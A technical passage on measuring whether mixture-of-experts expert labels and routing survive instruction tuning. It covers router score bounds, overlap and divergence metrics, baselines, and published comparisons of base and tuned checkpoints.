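Wang and colleagues put a limit on how far two tokens' scores can differ. Their Proposition 1 covers any two tokens a and b in the same layer of one model:

‖Phₐ − Ph_b‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hₐ − h_b)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hₐ − h_b)‖

Here Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the model's hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies along those directions. The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts, then uses the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths.

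The last term is usually negligible. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, almost all of the difference between two tokens lay within the 1,200 main directions. The proposition then means that tokens with similar hidden states have similar router scores. The reverse does not hold, since in the middle layers of five models, some pairs of tokens with very different hidden states had similar scores and others did not.

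Applying this to two checkpoints is an inference, because Wang and colleagues compare tokens within one model. The algebra holds for any two vectors, so h and h' can take the place of the two tokens. The change in the router then adds a term of its own:

‖P'h' − Ph‖ ≤ ‖P'Π‖ · ‖Π(h' − h)‖ + ‖P'(I − Π)(h' − h)‖ + ‖(P' − P)h‖

If tuning changes both the hidden states and the router only slightly, the scores also change only slightly. The finding that the middle term is negligible may not apply to instruction tuning, because tuning could move hidden states in directions along which ordinary tokens hardly differ.

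Similar scores also do not guarantee that the router picks the same experts, because a very small change can flip a near tie. The inequality guarantees the same experts only if its whole right-hand side is below γ/2. It will seldom be that small, because the limit is loose, and the actual score differences in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were far below it. The inequality is a reason to expect stable routing after light tuning, but running both checkpoints and comparing their scores directly is an easier way to check.

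### Four ways a label can fail

A hypothetical expert has the label "closes LaTeX brackets", much like a real expert in layer 15 of OLMoE. In the base checkpoint, the label is correct about the expert's routing, its output and the effect of removing it.

**The router may send the expert different tokens.** The instruct checkpoint's router might send this expert tokens from Python and JSON, and send most LaTeX tokens elsewhere. The label's claim that the expert receives LaTeX tokens would then be false, although the expert might still promote a closing brace if a LaTeX token reached it. Running both checkpoints on the same texts and comparing the experts they select for each token would reveal the change. A detection test with new passages from the instruct checkpoint would also reveal it, because precision falls if LaTeX passages no longer activate the expert, and recall falls if other passages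 now do. Counting how often the expert runs could miss the change, since the expert may have gained as many tokens as it lost.

**The same tokens reach the expert, but its weights produce a different output.** The expert might still run on tokens inside formulas but now promote the words of an explanation. The output claim is then false, and the removal claim probably is too. A routing comparison would show perfect agreement and miss the change. One can find it by feeding the same vector h to the old and new versions of the expert and comparing their outputs, or by repeating the trigger-target test on the instruct checkpoint. Tuning may also have changed the unembedding, so to compare the tokens the two versions promote, one should use the same unembedding matrix for both outputs.

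Tuning is most likely to change the experts that process its data. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token provides no direct gradient to an expert that the router did not select for it. OLMoE's tuning data contains a lot of mathematics and code, so a LaTeX expert would probably receive many updates. An expert for patent citations would probably receive fewer, so its output claim should be safer. Its routing claim lacks this protection because OLMoE's softmax covers all 64 scores, so even a token that never reaches an expert can produce a gradient for that expert's row in the router.

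Some indirect evidence suggests that tuning changes experts when it can modify them. Janati and colleagues used changes in Mixtral's router during tuning to decide which half of the experts to keep. These changes were a poorer guide when adapters modified every part of the model. Accuracy after the other experts were deleted was 24.4 percent, compared with 27.5 percent when only the router had adapters. The researchers suggest that training with adapters everywhere could lower the loss by changing what experts compute instead of which ones run. They did not measure the experts' outputs, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

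**The expert has not changed, but chat text seldom uses it.** If people mostly ask for emails and recipes, there are few LaTeX brackets to close. The label is still correct, and removing the expert would still harm LaTeX. But the expert no longer matters much to the model's everyday work, since removing it would have almost no effect on chat text. Comparing routing on ordinary text or comparing outputs would not reveal this. Detecting it requires counting how often the expert runs in real conversations, including the model's own replies, and measuring the effect of an ablation there. Running the base checkpoint on the same conversations helps find the cause. If it hardly uses the expert either, the difference comes from the text rather than from tuning.

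**The expert keeps its old role and gains a new one.** It might close LaTeX brackets as before and also run on the marker that ends a user's turn. The routing claim is then partly false, because the expert no longer runs only rarely on anything else, and the output claim is incomplete. In a detection test on chat text, recall falls because the judge rejects the template passages, while precision on LaTeX stays high. A test on the original corpus would miss the new role because that corpus has hardly any template markers.

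Some new uses of this kind are unavoidable, because OLMoE's router has to select eight experts for a template marker even if none has a suitable role. Selection alone doesn't show that an expert has learned to do anything with the marker, so the expert's output has to be examined too. If the marker comes first in the text, this is preferably done with ordinary opening tokens as a control. Wang and colleagues found that the first token of a text has an extreme hidden state, so unusual routing there may have little to do with chat.

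The four failures leave different patterns across three measurements:

| What happened to the LaTeX expert | Selection on the same ordinary texts | Output for the same LaTeX input | Use on chat text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tokens reach it | changed | unchanged | may change |
| Its weights produce something else | unchanged | changed | may be unchanged |
| Chat text seldom calls on it | unchanged | unchanged | rare |
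| It gains a role on template tokens | unchanged | unchanged | includes template tokens |

A real expert may show several of these four cases at once. No single column separates all four, so a routing comparison alone cannot establish whether a label still holds.

### Why routing and function can come apart

The change in a layer's output shows what a routing comparison leaves out. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, split this change into one part from the routing weights and another from the input. They compared two runs of the same model, so its experts were identical. Two checkpoints need a third part for the change in the experts' own weights. With pᵢ set to zero for unselected experts, the full change is:

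y' − y = Σ (p'ᵢ − pᵢ) Eᵢ(h) + Σ p'ᵢ (E'ᵢ(h) − Eᵢ(h)) + Σ p'ᵢ (E'ᵢ(h') − E'ᵢ(h))

Only the first sum depends on a change in routing. If both checkpoints select the same experts with the same routing weights, it is zero, but the other two can still be large. The second sum comes from changes in the experts' parameters and the third from changes in their input.

The third sum can be large even when the router's scores do not change. Only differences between scores affect the selection, and with 64 experts there are at most 63 independent differences. Labzin and colleagues confirm that only 63 directions in OLMoE's 2,048-dimensional hidden state can affect which experts the router prefers. Tuning could change h along the other 1,985 directions without affecting selection in that layer, but these changes can still alter the experts' outputs because the experts' matrices are much larger than the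 router's.

Caruzzo and colleagues measured the routing and input parts in seven models by giving each model questions with and without a worked example. The input part was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing part. In three of the models, adding only the routing part to the layers' outputs changed 3 to 4 percent of next-token choices, less than half as many as the worked example changed. Random vectors of the same length produced 58 to 74 percent as many changes, so much of the routing part's effect came from the size of the disturbance and not from which experts ran. These experiments involved no tuning, but they show that comparing only routing can miss most of what changes in a layer.

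Changed routing is equally weak evidence of changed function. In a simple case given by Jin and colleagues, one expert replaces another that has the same routing weight and produces the same output for that input, so the layer's output stays the same. Real experts are rarely so interchangeable, but the layer's output can still change little. Wang, Gu and colleagues sent the same hidden state through the old and new selections of experts in their merged models. The combined outputs pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98, even though the individual experts that had left and joined had almost unrelated outputs, with similarities below 0.1.

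Much of that agreement comes from experts that both selections share, since random selections with the same overlap and routing weights scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower. That gap suggests that the new experts partly compensate for the ones they replaced. Cosine similarity doesn't measure length, so the new output could also be weaker or stronger than the old one. Still, the size of a routing change did not predict whether restoring the old selection would improve the model's next-token predictions, and restoring it throughout a set of exam questions did not reliably improve accuracy.

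An individual expert's label can become false even when its layer is stable, however. If the LaTeX expert stops running inside formulas and other experts in the layer process those tokens instead, the model may close brackets as well as before, but anyone who used the old label to find the component responsible would pick the wrong expert. A change in which tokens reach the expert also does not show what it would do with a LaTeX token, because that depends on its own weights and its input.

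## How to measure routing change between two checkpoints

Comparing routing is the check that takes the least work for testing whether a label still describes when an expert runs. It requires running both checkpoints once on some text, without writing new labels or setting up a judge. It can't show whether the expert's output has changed. The result also depends heavily on the choice of text and measure, and two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same token.

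### One text, two checkpoints

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Convert a text into a sequence of tokens, and check that both checkpoints' tokenizers produce the same sequence.
2. Feed that sequence to the base checkpoint and to the instruct checkpoint, without letting either one generate anything.
3. At every token and every mixture-of-experts layer, save all the router scores and the list of selected experts.
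4. Compare the two records token by token, and only then take averages.

Saving the selected experts as well as the scores is worthwhile, because some routers add a correction to the scores before choosing. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonlight-16B-A3B does this, so its highest raw scores may not match the experts that ran. Storage is rarely a problem. OLMoE produces 1,024 router scores per token, so the scores for a million tokens take up about 4 gigabytes per checkpoint at 32-bit precision. Shared experts should be left out, since they would only inflate the agreement between checkpoints.

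Researchers who train models with reinforcement learning already use this design to check whether the model in training still routes an answer the way it did when it sampled the answer. Jin and colleagues feed the finished answer back in, a technique called teacher forcing, and record which experts run. *PR2* (2026) uses the term router drift for cases where an old snapshot and the current model route the same text differently. Lee and colleagues use the same 5,000 or so held-out tokens per subject to compare base models with versions they trained further.

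Tuning also changes the layers before each router, so the router receives different hidden states even when the tokens are the same. Any resulting difference in routing should still count, because it also happens when people use the instruct checkpoint.

### Why the checkpoints should not write their own answers

Comparing the experts that the two checkpoints use while answering the same question would mix the effect of instruction tuning with the effect of differences in the text they write. Different text changes routing even when the weights are identical.

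In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect within a single model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which runs 8 of 256 experts per token, wrote 851 complete C programs in response to one request for a sorting function. The team lined up pairs of programs and compared the experts at corresponding positions using Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Where both programs had the same token, the average was 0.65 if they compiled to identical assembly code and 0.48 if they did not. Where the tokens differed, it was about 0.18 in both cases. An unchanged model can therefore have only about 30 percent of its selected experts in common between two outputs where their tokens differ.

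The problem gets worse as the answers go on. In 20 pairs of programs that branched from the same point, the share of positions with the same token fell from 20 percent just after the branch to 2 percent later. Even where the tokens matched, similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.29 within 200 tokens, because the surrounding text had changed.

Different text also affects some layers more than others. In the first layer, similarity was 0.83 for matching tokens in equivalent programs and 0.09 for different tokens. In a middle layer, the figures were closer, at 0.62 and 0.22. If each checkpoint wrote its own answer, the differences between layers would come partly from the text and could easily be mistaken for the effects of tuning. These figures come from one model and one programming request, so other texts will give different values, but the differences are large enough to rule out comparing answers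 the checkpoints write themselves.

One can still use the instruct checkpoint's answers by generating them first, then feeding the finished conversations to both checkpoints. The instruct checkpoint assigns high probability to its own answers, but the base checkpoint may not, so the comparison is worth repeating with answers written by people.

### Three kinds of text

Ordinary text, instructions without the chat template and instructions with it should be run separately, because each answers a different question.

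Ordinary text should come from the corpus used for labelling, or one like it. The labels were written for this kind of input, so if an expert now runs on different tokens, the cause is the change in weights. Plain instructions show whether routing has changed more on the kind of request tuning focused on. Adding the template shows how routing changes in the format people actually use.

Both checkpoints should receive exactly the same tokens, including any template markers. If the base checkpoint gets plain text and the instruct checkpoint gets the same text inside a template, any difference in routing could come from the weights or from the template. To measure the effect of the template itself, one can run a single checkpoint with and without it and compare the routing of the words that appear in both versions.

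Routing agreement on template markers should be reported separately. These markers can make up a large share of the tokens in a short exchange, and the base checkpoint may have seen few of them in training. Low agreement on them would lower the average but would be weak evidence about whether a label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" still holds.

Routing should also be measured separately for questions and answers. Lee and colleagues measured how often each expert in the base version of Moonlight ran on mathematics and on code, and compared the two usage patterns by cosine similarity. The similarity was 0.44 for questions and 0.79 for answers, so the subject affected routing much more while the model processed the question. Pooling questions and answers would make the result depend on the length of the answers.

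### Counting the experts in common

Let S be the set of k experts that the base checkpoint selects for a token in one layer, and S' the set that the instruct checkpoint selects. The two simplest measures are

routing overlap = |S ∩ S'| / k

Jaccard similarity = |S ∩ S'| / |S ∪ S'|

For example, in a layer with four experts and k = 2, the base router's scores for one token might be (2.0, 1.2, 1.0, −0.5) and the instruct router's (2.0, 1.05, 1.10, −0.5). The base checkpoint selects experts 1 and 2, and the instruct checkpoint selects experts 1 and 3. They share one of two experts, so the overlap is 1/2. The two sets contain three distinct experts in total, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/3.

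When both checkpoints select k experts, either measure can be converted to the other using Jaccard = overlap / (2 − overlap). Jaccard is lower than overlap unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common. An overlap of 80 percent is a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, so figures from papers that use different measures are comparable only after conversion. In models that let the number of experts vary by token, this conversion can fail, and empty sets need a rule. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) counts two empty sets as full agreement, and an empty set paired with a non-empty one as no agreement.

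Neither measure reflects how far the scores moved. In the example, shifts of 0.15 and 0.10 were enough to swap two nearly tied experts. An expert falling from first place to last would have lowered the overlap by the same amount. Because the scores are saved, one can also exclude near ties by counting only changes in which an expert's selection margin was above some minimum.

Muennighoff and colleagues used overlap to follow OLMoE through pretraining, under the name router saturation. For a checkpoint at time t and the final pretraining checkpoint T, they calculate

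saturation(t) = (1/n) Σ |Sᵢ(t) ∩ Sᵢ(T)| / k

where the sum runs over all n tokens. To use it here, one puts the base checkpoint in place of t and the instruct checkpoint in place of T. On a sample of web text, saturation had reached up to about 60 percent after 1 percent of pretraining and up to about 80 percent after 40 percent of it. Later layers settled earlier, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. As Muennighoff and colleagues point out, routing weights can still change even at a saturation of 100 percent.

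They also calculated saturation for the top expert alone, which settled more slowly than the full set of eight. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) found the opposite, with higher agreement for the top one, two or four experts than for all eight, so it is best to report both the top expert and the full set. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses "router saturation" differently, to mean how evenly a router spreads its probability over the experts, which needs only one checkpoint to measure.

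### Allowing for chance

Two routers that picked experts at random would still sometimes pick the same ones. If each picks k of N experts, any expert in the first set has a k/N chance of being in the second, so the expected share of experts in common is k/N. For OLMoE this is 8/64, or 12.5 percent. For its top expert alone it is 1/64, or 1.6 percent.

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, subtract this chance level and rescale the rest:

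corrected overlap = (overlap − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a statistic for how far two people agree when they sort items into categories. An overlap of 80 percent in OLMoE becomes

(0.80 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.77

In the example with four experts, the corrected overlap is zero, because two random pairs out of four share one expert on average.

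The correction matters most when comparing models. Olson and colleagues needed it because they tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning in six models with very different designs. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of its 8 experts, while DeepSeek-R1 runs 8 of 256 plus a shared expert. An overlap of 40 percent would therefore give a corrected value of 0.20 for Mixtral and 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1.

The formula assumes that a random router would use all experts equally often, which real routers don't. In one layer of Qwen3.5, Hayashi and colleagues found an expert that ran on 67 percent of tokens and another that never ran. Two checkpoints that both favor the same popular experts will agree often, even if neither router pays any attention to the token. If fᵢ is the share of tokens on which the base checkpoint selects expert i, and f'ᵢ is the same share for the instruct checkpoint, the chance level becomes

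Σ fᵢ f'ᵢ / k

If 8 of 64 experts each run on half of all tokens and the other 56 share the remaining selections equally in both checkpoints, chance overlap is 28.6 percent instead of 12.5 percent. An observed overlap of 80 percent then gives a corrected value of 0.72 instead of 0.77. Comparing the base checkpoint's selection for each token with the instruct checkpoint's selection for a randomly chosen other token estimates the same chance level without a formula. This preserves how often each expert is selected but removes any overlap that comes from routing the same token.

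### Comparing the whole distribution

Measures of divergence use the router's probabilities for all the experts, including those that do not run. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base probabilities p to the instruct probabilities p' is

KL(p ‖ p') = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p'ᵢ)

It changes if the two checkpoints trade places, and it has no upper limit, so a few tokens can dominate an average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + p') / 2:

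JSD(p, p') = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p' ‖ m)

With base-2 logarithms its highest possible value is 1 bit.

In the worked example, the softmax turns the base scores into probabilities of about (0.527, 0.237, 0.194, 0.043) and the instruct scores into (0.533, 0.206, 0.217, 0.044). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.001 bits, although half the selected experts have changed. The divergence can also be much larger when the selected experts stay the same. If the instruct scores were (1.2, 2.0, 1.0, −0.5) instead, experts 1 and 2 would swap ranks but both would still run, so the overlap would be perfect. However, expert 1's routing weight would fall from 0.53 to 0.24, and the divergence would be about 66 times as large.

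| Measure | Experts 2 and 3 swap at the cut-off | Experts 1 and 2 swap above it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing overlap | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence | 0.005 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.001 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Entropy-normalised divergence | 0.003 | 0.22 |

Overlap tests a label's routing claim more directly than divergence does, because it records whether the expert ran. Divergence is a useful second measure. Low overlap with tiny divergence suggests near ties between experts. If overlap is perfect but divergence is high, the router still picks the same experts but has changed the weights it gives them.

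The last row of the table uses a formula from Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, who compared how models route English and other languages. They divide the Jensen-Shannon divergence by the gap between the highest possible entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions:

normalised divergence = JSD(p, p') / (log₂ N − ½[H(p) + H(p')])

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two routing distributions can be normalised by dividing it by the gap between log₂ N and the mean entropy of the two distributions, where N is the number of experts. The entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the experts, and it equals log₂ N when the spread is perfectly even. Normalising allows for the fact that two nearly even distributions can't differ by much. The normalised value lies between 0 and 1, but it reaches 1 whenever two different distributions average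 to a perfectly even one. With four experts, (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) have a divergence of just 0.03 bits and a normalised divergence of 1. If two routers with 64 experts each put all their probability on a different expert, they disagree completely, but their normalised divergence is 0.17. A comparison of two checkpoints that reports the normalised divergence should therefore give the plain divergence as well.

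*Expert Threshold Routing* calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence by giving every selected expert an equal share, ignoring the router's probabilities. When both checkpoints select k experts, this version equals 1 minus the overlap, so it adds no information beyond the overlap. For the worked token it is 0.5 bits, compared with 0.001 bits when calculated from the probabilities.

### What averages over tokens hide

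The cheapest comparison counts how often each expert runs in each checkpoint and ignores which tokens it runs on. Suppose a layer has three experts, one of which runs on each token, and expert 1 has the label "closes LaTeX brackets":

| Token | Expert in the base checkpoint | Expert in the instruct checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| first closing bracket | 1 | 2 |
| second closing bracket | 1 | 3 |
| "the" | 2 | 1 |
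| "of" | 3 | 1 |

Expert 1 runs on half the tokens in both checkpoints, and experts 2 and 3 run on a quarter each. The usage frequencies are identical, so their divergence is zero and their correlation is 1. But every token goes to a different expert in the second checkpoint, and the label no longer holds.

Averaging the router's probabilities has the same effect. Suppose each router gives its selected expert a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1. Calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each token and then averaging gives 0.45 bits, while averaging the probabilities first gives zero. In general, the divergence between averages is never larger than the average of the divergences, so any error from averaging first underestimates the change.

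This happens in practice too. Lee and colleagues trained Moonlight on code with and without a load-balancing loss. The two versions diverged from the base model's expert usage by similar amounts, 0.081 and 0.084, but their expert overlap with the base model on the same tokens was 39 and 48 percent.

Several published measures average routing over tokens before comparing it. Deng and colleagues average the routing probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, count how often each expert runs for each language and define similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both teams have little choice but to average first, because they compare different languages, which have no matching tokens. Two checkpoints can process the same tokens, so their routing can be compared token by token. The formula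 from Chen and colleagues also needs rescaling before reuse, because their model runs eight experts per token and its usage frequencies add up to 8 instead of 1. Without rescaling, the divergence could be as high as 8 bits and the similarity could be negative.

Correlating the usage frequencies has two further weaknesses. First, it ignores the size of the differences between experts. If half the experts in a layer of OLMoE each run on 15 percent of tokens and the rest on 10 percent, and tuning changes these figures to 20 and 5, the correlation is still 1 although half the experts now run half as often. Second, the correlation can be low merely because load balancing has made the frequencies almost equal, so that small random differences determine it. OLMoE uses its experts fairly evenly on general web text but very unevenly on arXiv papers, so a correlation for arXiv text would be more informative.

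Usage frequencies are still useful for showing whether an expert has become rare in chat.

### How much change to expect anyway

Two identical checkpoints can score below 100 percent overlap, and a score of 90 percent between different checkpoints is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline. Computers round numbers at every step, and the order of additions can vary with the software, the hardware and the number of texts processed together. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied experts runs.

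In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a program for running models, then fed the same text through the same weights in Megatron, a program for training them. About 10 percent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Each decision selects eight experts, and at least one of them changes when the decision differs, so comparing a checkpoint with itself across these two programs would show an overlap of at most about 98.75 percent.

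*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more disagreement in a model that runs four experts per token. Two programs selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers, and 8 percent of tokens had the same experts in every layer. Two different sets of four can share at most three experts, so the overlap would be at most about 96 percent.

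Both checkpoints should therefore run in the same program, at the same numerical precision and with the texts grouped the same way. It also helps to run the base checkpoint twice with different groupings and use the overlap between the two runs as the practical maximum. The figures above come from different programs, so a careful setup should do better.

Results can also vary between two samples of the same kind of text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the most important neurons inside the experts for a subject, and the selections from two separate sets of documents on that subject overlapped by only 51 to 76 percent. Neurons are far more numerous than experts, so these figures don't provide a target for routing overlap, but they show that a difference between samples can be mistaken for a difference between models. Running both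 checkpoints on the same tokens prevents sample differences from lowering the overlap, but the result can still be unrepresentative. Splitting the documents in half and calculating everything on each half shows how stable the figures are. If the base checkpoint's usage frequencies differ as much between the two halves as they do from the instruct checkpoint's, they give no evidence of change.

Randomly shuffling the instruct checkpoint's expert numbers within each layer gives the lowest reference point for overlap. The expected overlap after shuffling is exactly k/N, however unevenly the router uses the experts. If the real overlap is no higher, file conversion may have reordered the experts, or the script may be comparing the wrong layers. These errors are worth ruling out before attributing the result to tuning.

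### Results for each expert

A label describes one expert in one layer, and it could become completely false without visibly changing the layer's average overlap. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, the average expert accounts for 1/128 of the selections. If it lost all its tokens to other experts and nothing else changed, the layer's overlap would fall by 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the drop of at least 1.25 points that rounding errors caused in the comparison by Ma and colleagues.

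The same records can be sorted by expert instead of by token. Let T be the set of tokens on which an expert runs in the base checkpoint, and T' the set on which it runs in the instruct checkpoint. Two figures then describe what happened to it:

share kept = |T ∩ T'| / |T|

share new = (|T'| − |T ∩ T'|) / |T'|

Suppose an expert runs on 1,000 tokens in the base checkpoint and 1,500 in the instruct checkpoint, with 900 in common. It has kept 90 percent of its old tokens, but 40 percent of its current tokens are new. The label may still describe most of the expert's current tokens, but it probably misses many of the new ones. A single overlap figure would not distinguish this expert from one that lost tokens and gained none. Both percentages should be compared with the same percentages from two runs of the base checkpoint, because an expert often selected by a narrow margin will lose and gain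 tokens through rounding differences alone.

Measuring a single expert takes much more text than measuring an average over many. The 5,000 tokens per subject that Lee and colleagues used are enough for an average over many experts and layers. But an expert that runs on 1 percent of them has only 50 tokens, and if it kept 60 percent of these, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because neighboring tokens are not independent, so error estimates should resample whole documents. Some experts will have no result because they never run. In the study by Hayashi and colleagues, one expert never ran on 244,216 tokens of C programs. This doesn't show whether a label for another kind of text still holds, which can only be tested by running text that should activate the expert.

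The comparison should also report routing change separately for each layer. During pretraining, routing in OLMoE's first layer settled much more slowly than in the others, and Olson and colleagues found that a word's meaning affects routing most in the middle layers. If tuning changes routing in only a few layers, the average over all layers will look like a moderate change everywhere, and anyone using it to choose which labels to retest would pick the wrong ones.

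## What comparisons of base and instruct checkpoints have found

Published comparisons of base and tuned checkpoints measure how often experts run, which neurons inside them matter most and, for one model, which experts run on each token, but they do not test expert labels. They suggest that most of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning, and that an expert can keep running about as often as before while many of the tokens it runs on change.

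### How often each expert runs

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, compared Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B with its chat version on 1,200 instructions of six kinds. A language model wrote half, and the rest came from public datasets. For each instruction, the team recorded the share of tokens on which each expert ran in each layer. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two checkpoints' shares across all experts and layers, and averaged the correlations for each kind of instruction. They also compared the most active neurons in the two checkpoints.

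| Kind of instruction | Expert usage (correlation) | Most active neurons (Jaccard similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Code | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| General questions | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Open-ended writing | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Summarization | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The usage correlations are better evidence than comparing totals over a whole corpus, because each one covers a single instruction. For a one-token text, the correlation would equal the chance-corrected overlap from the previous section, since each expert either runs or does not. In longer instructions, an expert's gains on some tokens can still offset its losses on others.

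The high values probably don't come from a few experts that are used heavily for every text. In the chat checkpoint, Zhang and colleagues found that expert usage correlated much more weakly between instructions of different kinds than between instructions of the same kind. But they measured routing only on the tokens of the instructions, not while the model writes its answer.

Expert usage changed more in Instella, an open model that runs 6 of 64 routed experts per token, though by a different measure. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examines published checkpoints of OLMoE and Instella from several stages of training. In Instella, the rank correlation of expert usage between the base checkpoint and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning averaged 0.788.

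This lower figure may not mean a larger change than in Qwen, because rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between experts. Suppose a layer sends each token to one of four experts, which receive 70, 11, 10 and 9 percent of tokens. If tuning changes these shares to 70, 9, 10 and 11 percent, the Pearson correlation is 0.999 but the rank correlation is 0.2. The 0.788 could reflect many small shifts of this kind or a few large ones, and only the large ones would be a serious problem for labels.

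### What changes inside the experts

A neuron in an expert is one of the intermediate values the expert calculates before its output. Zhang and colleagues counted a neuron as active on a token if the router selected its expert and the neuron's activation was above zero. They compared the neurons active most often in each checkpoint on the same instruction. If the two sets are the same size, Jaccard similarities of 0.44 to 0.59 mean that they share 61 to 74 percent of their neurons.

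The base and chat sets may differ in size, however. The paper describes them as a top percentile, but its formula keeps every neuron above a fixed frequency, and the team reports that the chat checkpoint has more such neurons than the base. If the chat set were 30 percent larger, the Jaccard similarity could not exceed 0.77 even if tuning kept every neuron in the base set. Routing also affects the result, because a neuron drops out of the set when the router stops selecting its expert. The low values alone therefore don't show that the experts' weights have changed. Three pairs of dense models, which have no experts, also scored low on the same measure, at 0.38 to 0.62.

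*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* measures neurons by the size of their contribution. If a is a neuron's activation on a token, p is its expert's routing weight, and w is the vector that the neuron adds to the output for each unit of activation, then its importance over a set of texts is

importance = √(Σ (p a)²) · ‖w‖

where the sum runs over all tokens, and p is zero when the expert does not run. This measure identifies neurons that models need. When the researchers removed the 10 percent of neurons that were most important for code, scores on two programming tests fell to at most 0.4 percent in all six models they tested. Removing a random 10 percent lowered scores on any task by at most about 16 percentage points.

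To track changes during training, the researchers ranked all the neurons in each layer by importance at each checkpoint and correlated the rankings from consecutive checkpoints. They also ranked experts by the total importance of their neurons and compared those rankings. The texts came from eleven groups, including mathematics, medicine, code, law and Chinese, with 64 documents in each. Every checkpoint of a model received the same tokens.

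The median neuron correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.997 to 0.998 after pretraining, compared with 0.842 to 0.939 during it. But each model has three steps after pretraining, and most of the change happens in one of them, so the median doesn't reflect the step that matters most for base labels.

| Step | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | Instella neurons | Instella experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
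| Base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DPO to final checkpoint | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

For labels made on the base model, 0.972 and 0.853 are more relevant than 0.997 because they compare the base model with the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Later steps change importance so little that labels tested on that checkpoint would probably hold about as well on the final one. This is an inference from importance, and a neuron or an expert can stay equally important while its function changes.

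### How large the change is compared with pretraining

The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, which makes the contrast between pretraining and tuning hard to interpret. OLMoE's 34 pretraining checkpoints run from 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens, so adjacent checkpoints are 150 billion tokens apart on average, or about 3 percent of pretraining. Tuning the first OLMoE took about 2.4 percent as much processor time as pretraining it. Judged roughly by computation, supervised fine-tuning changed neuron importance less than a typical stretch of pretraining of similar size. The comparison is rough because its tuned checkpoints come from the later OLMoE release.

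The lower pretraining figure, 0.842, comes from OpenMoE, whose checkpoints are up to 200 billion tokens apart in a run of 1.1 trillion. OpenMoE is also a different model from Instella, with 32 larger experts per layer instead of 64, so comparing the two cannot show how a single model changed over its whole training.

Judged by mean neuron correlation, supervised fine-tuning changed both Instella and OLMoE more than the training just before it did. In Instella, the correlation was 0.917 from pretraining to an intermediate stage, 0.930 from there to the base checkpoint, and 0.849 across supervised fine-tuning. In OLMoE, it was 0.986 across 80 billion tokens from the last stretch of pretraining and 0.970 across supervised fine-tuning.

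The researchers also split each change in importance into shifts between experts and shifts among the neurons within an expert. In Instella, shifts within experts made up about 57 percent of the total during supervised fine-tuning and 62 to 71 percent in the other four steps. Changes in how much each expert contributes therefore made up a larger share during supervised fine-tuning than in the other steps. Even so, shifts within experts were the larger part in 247 of the 286 combinations of layer and text group, and comparing only whole experts would miss them.

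Such hidden change is clearer in pretraining. The researchers looked for steps in which at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. They chose 240 cases in OLMoE using one set of documents, and 209 met both conditions again on other documents. An expert's share of the routing load can thus stay nearly constant while the neurons it uses change. Stable usage therefore can't rule out a change in the expert's function, though these results don't establish one.

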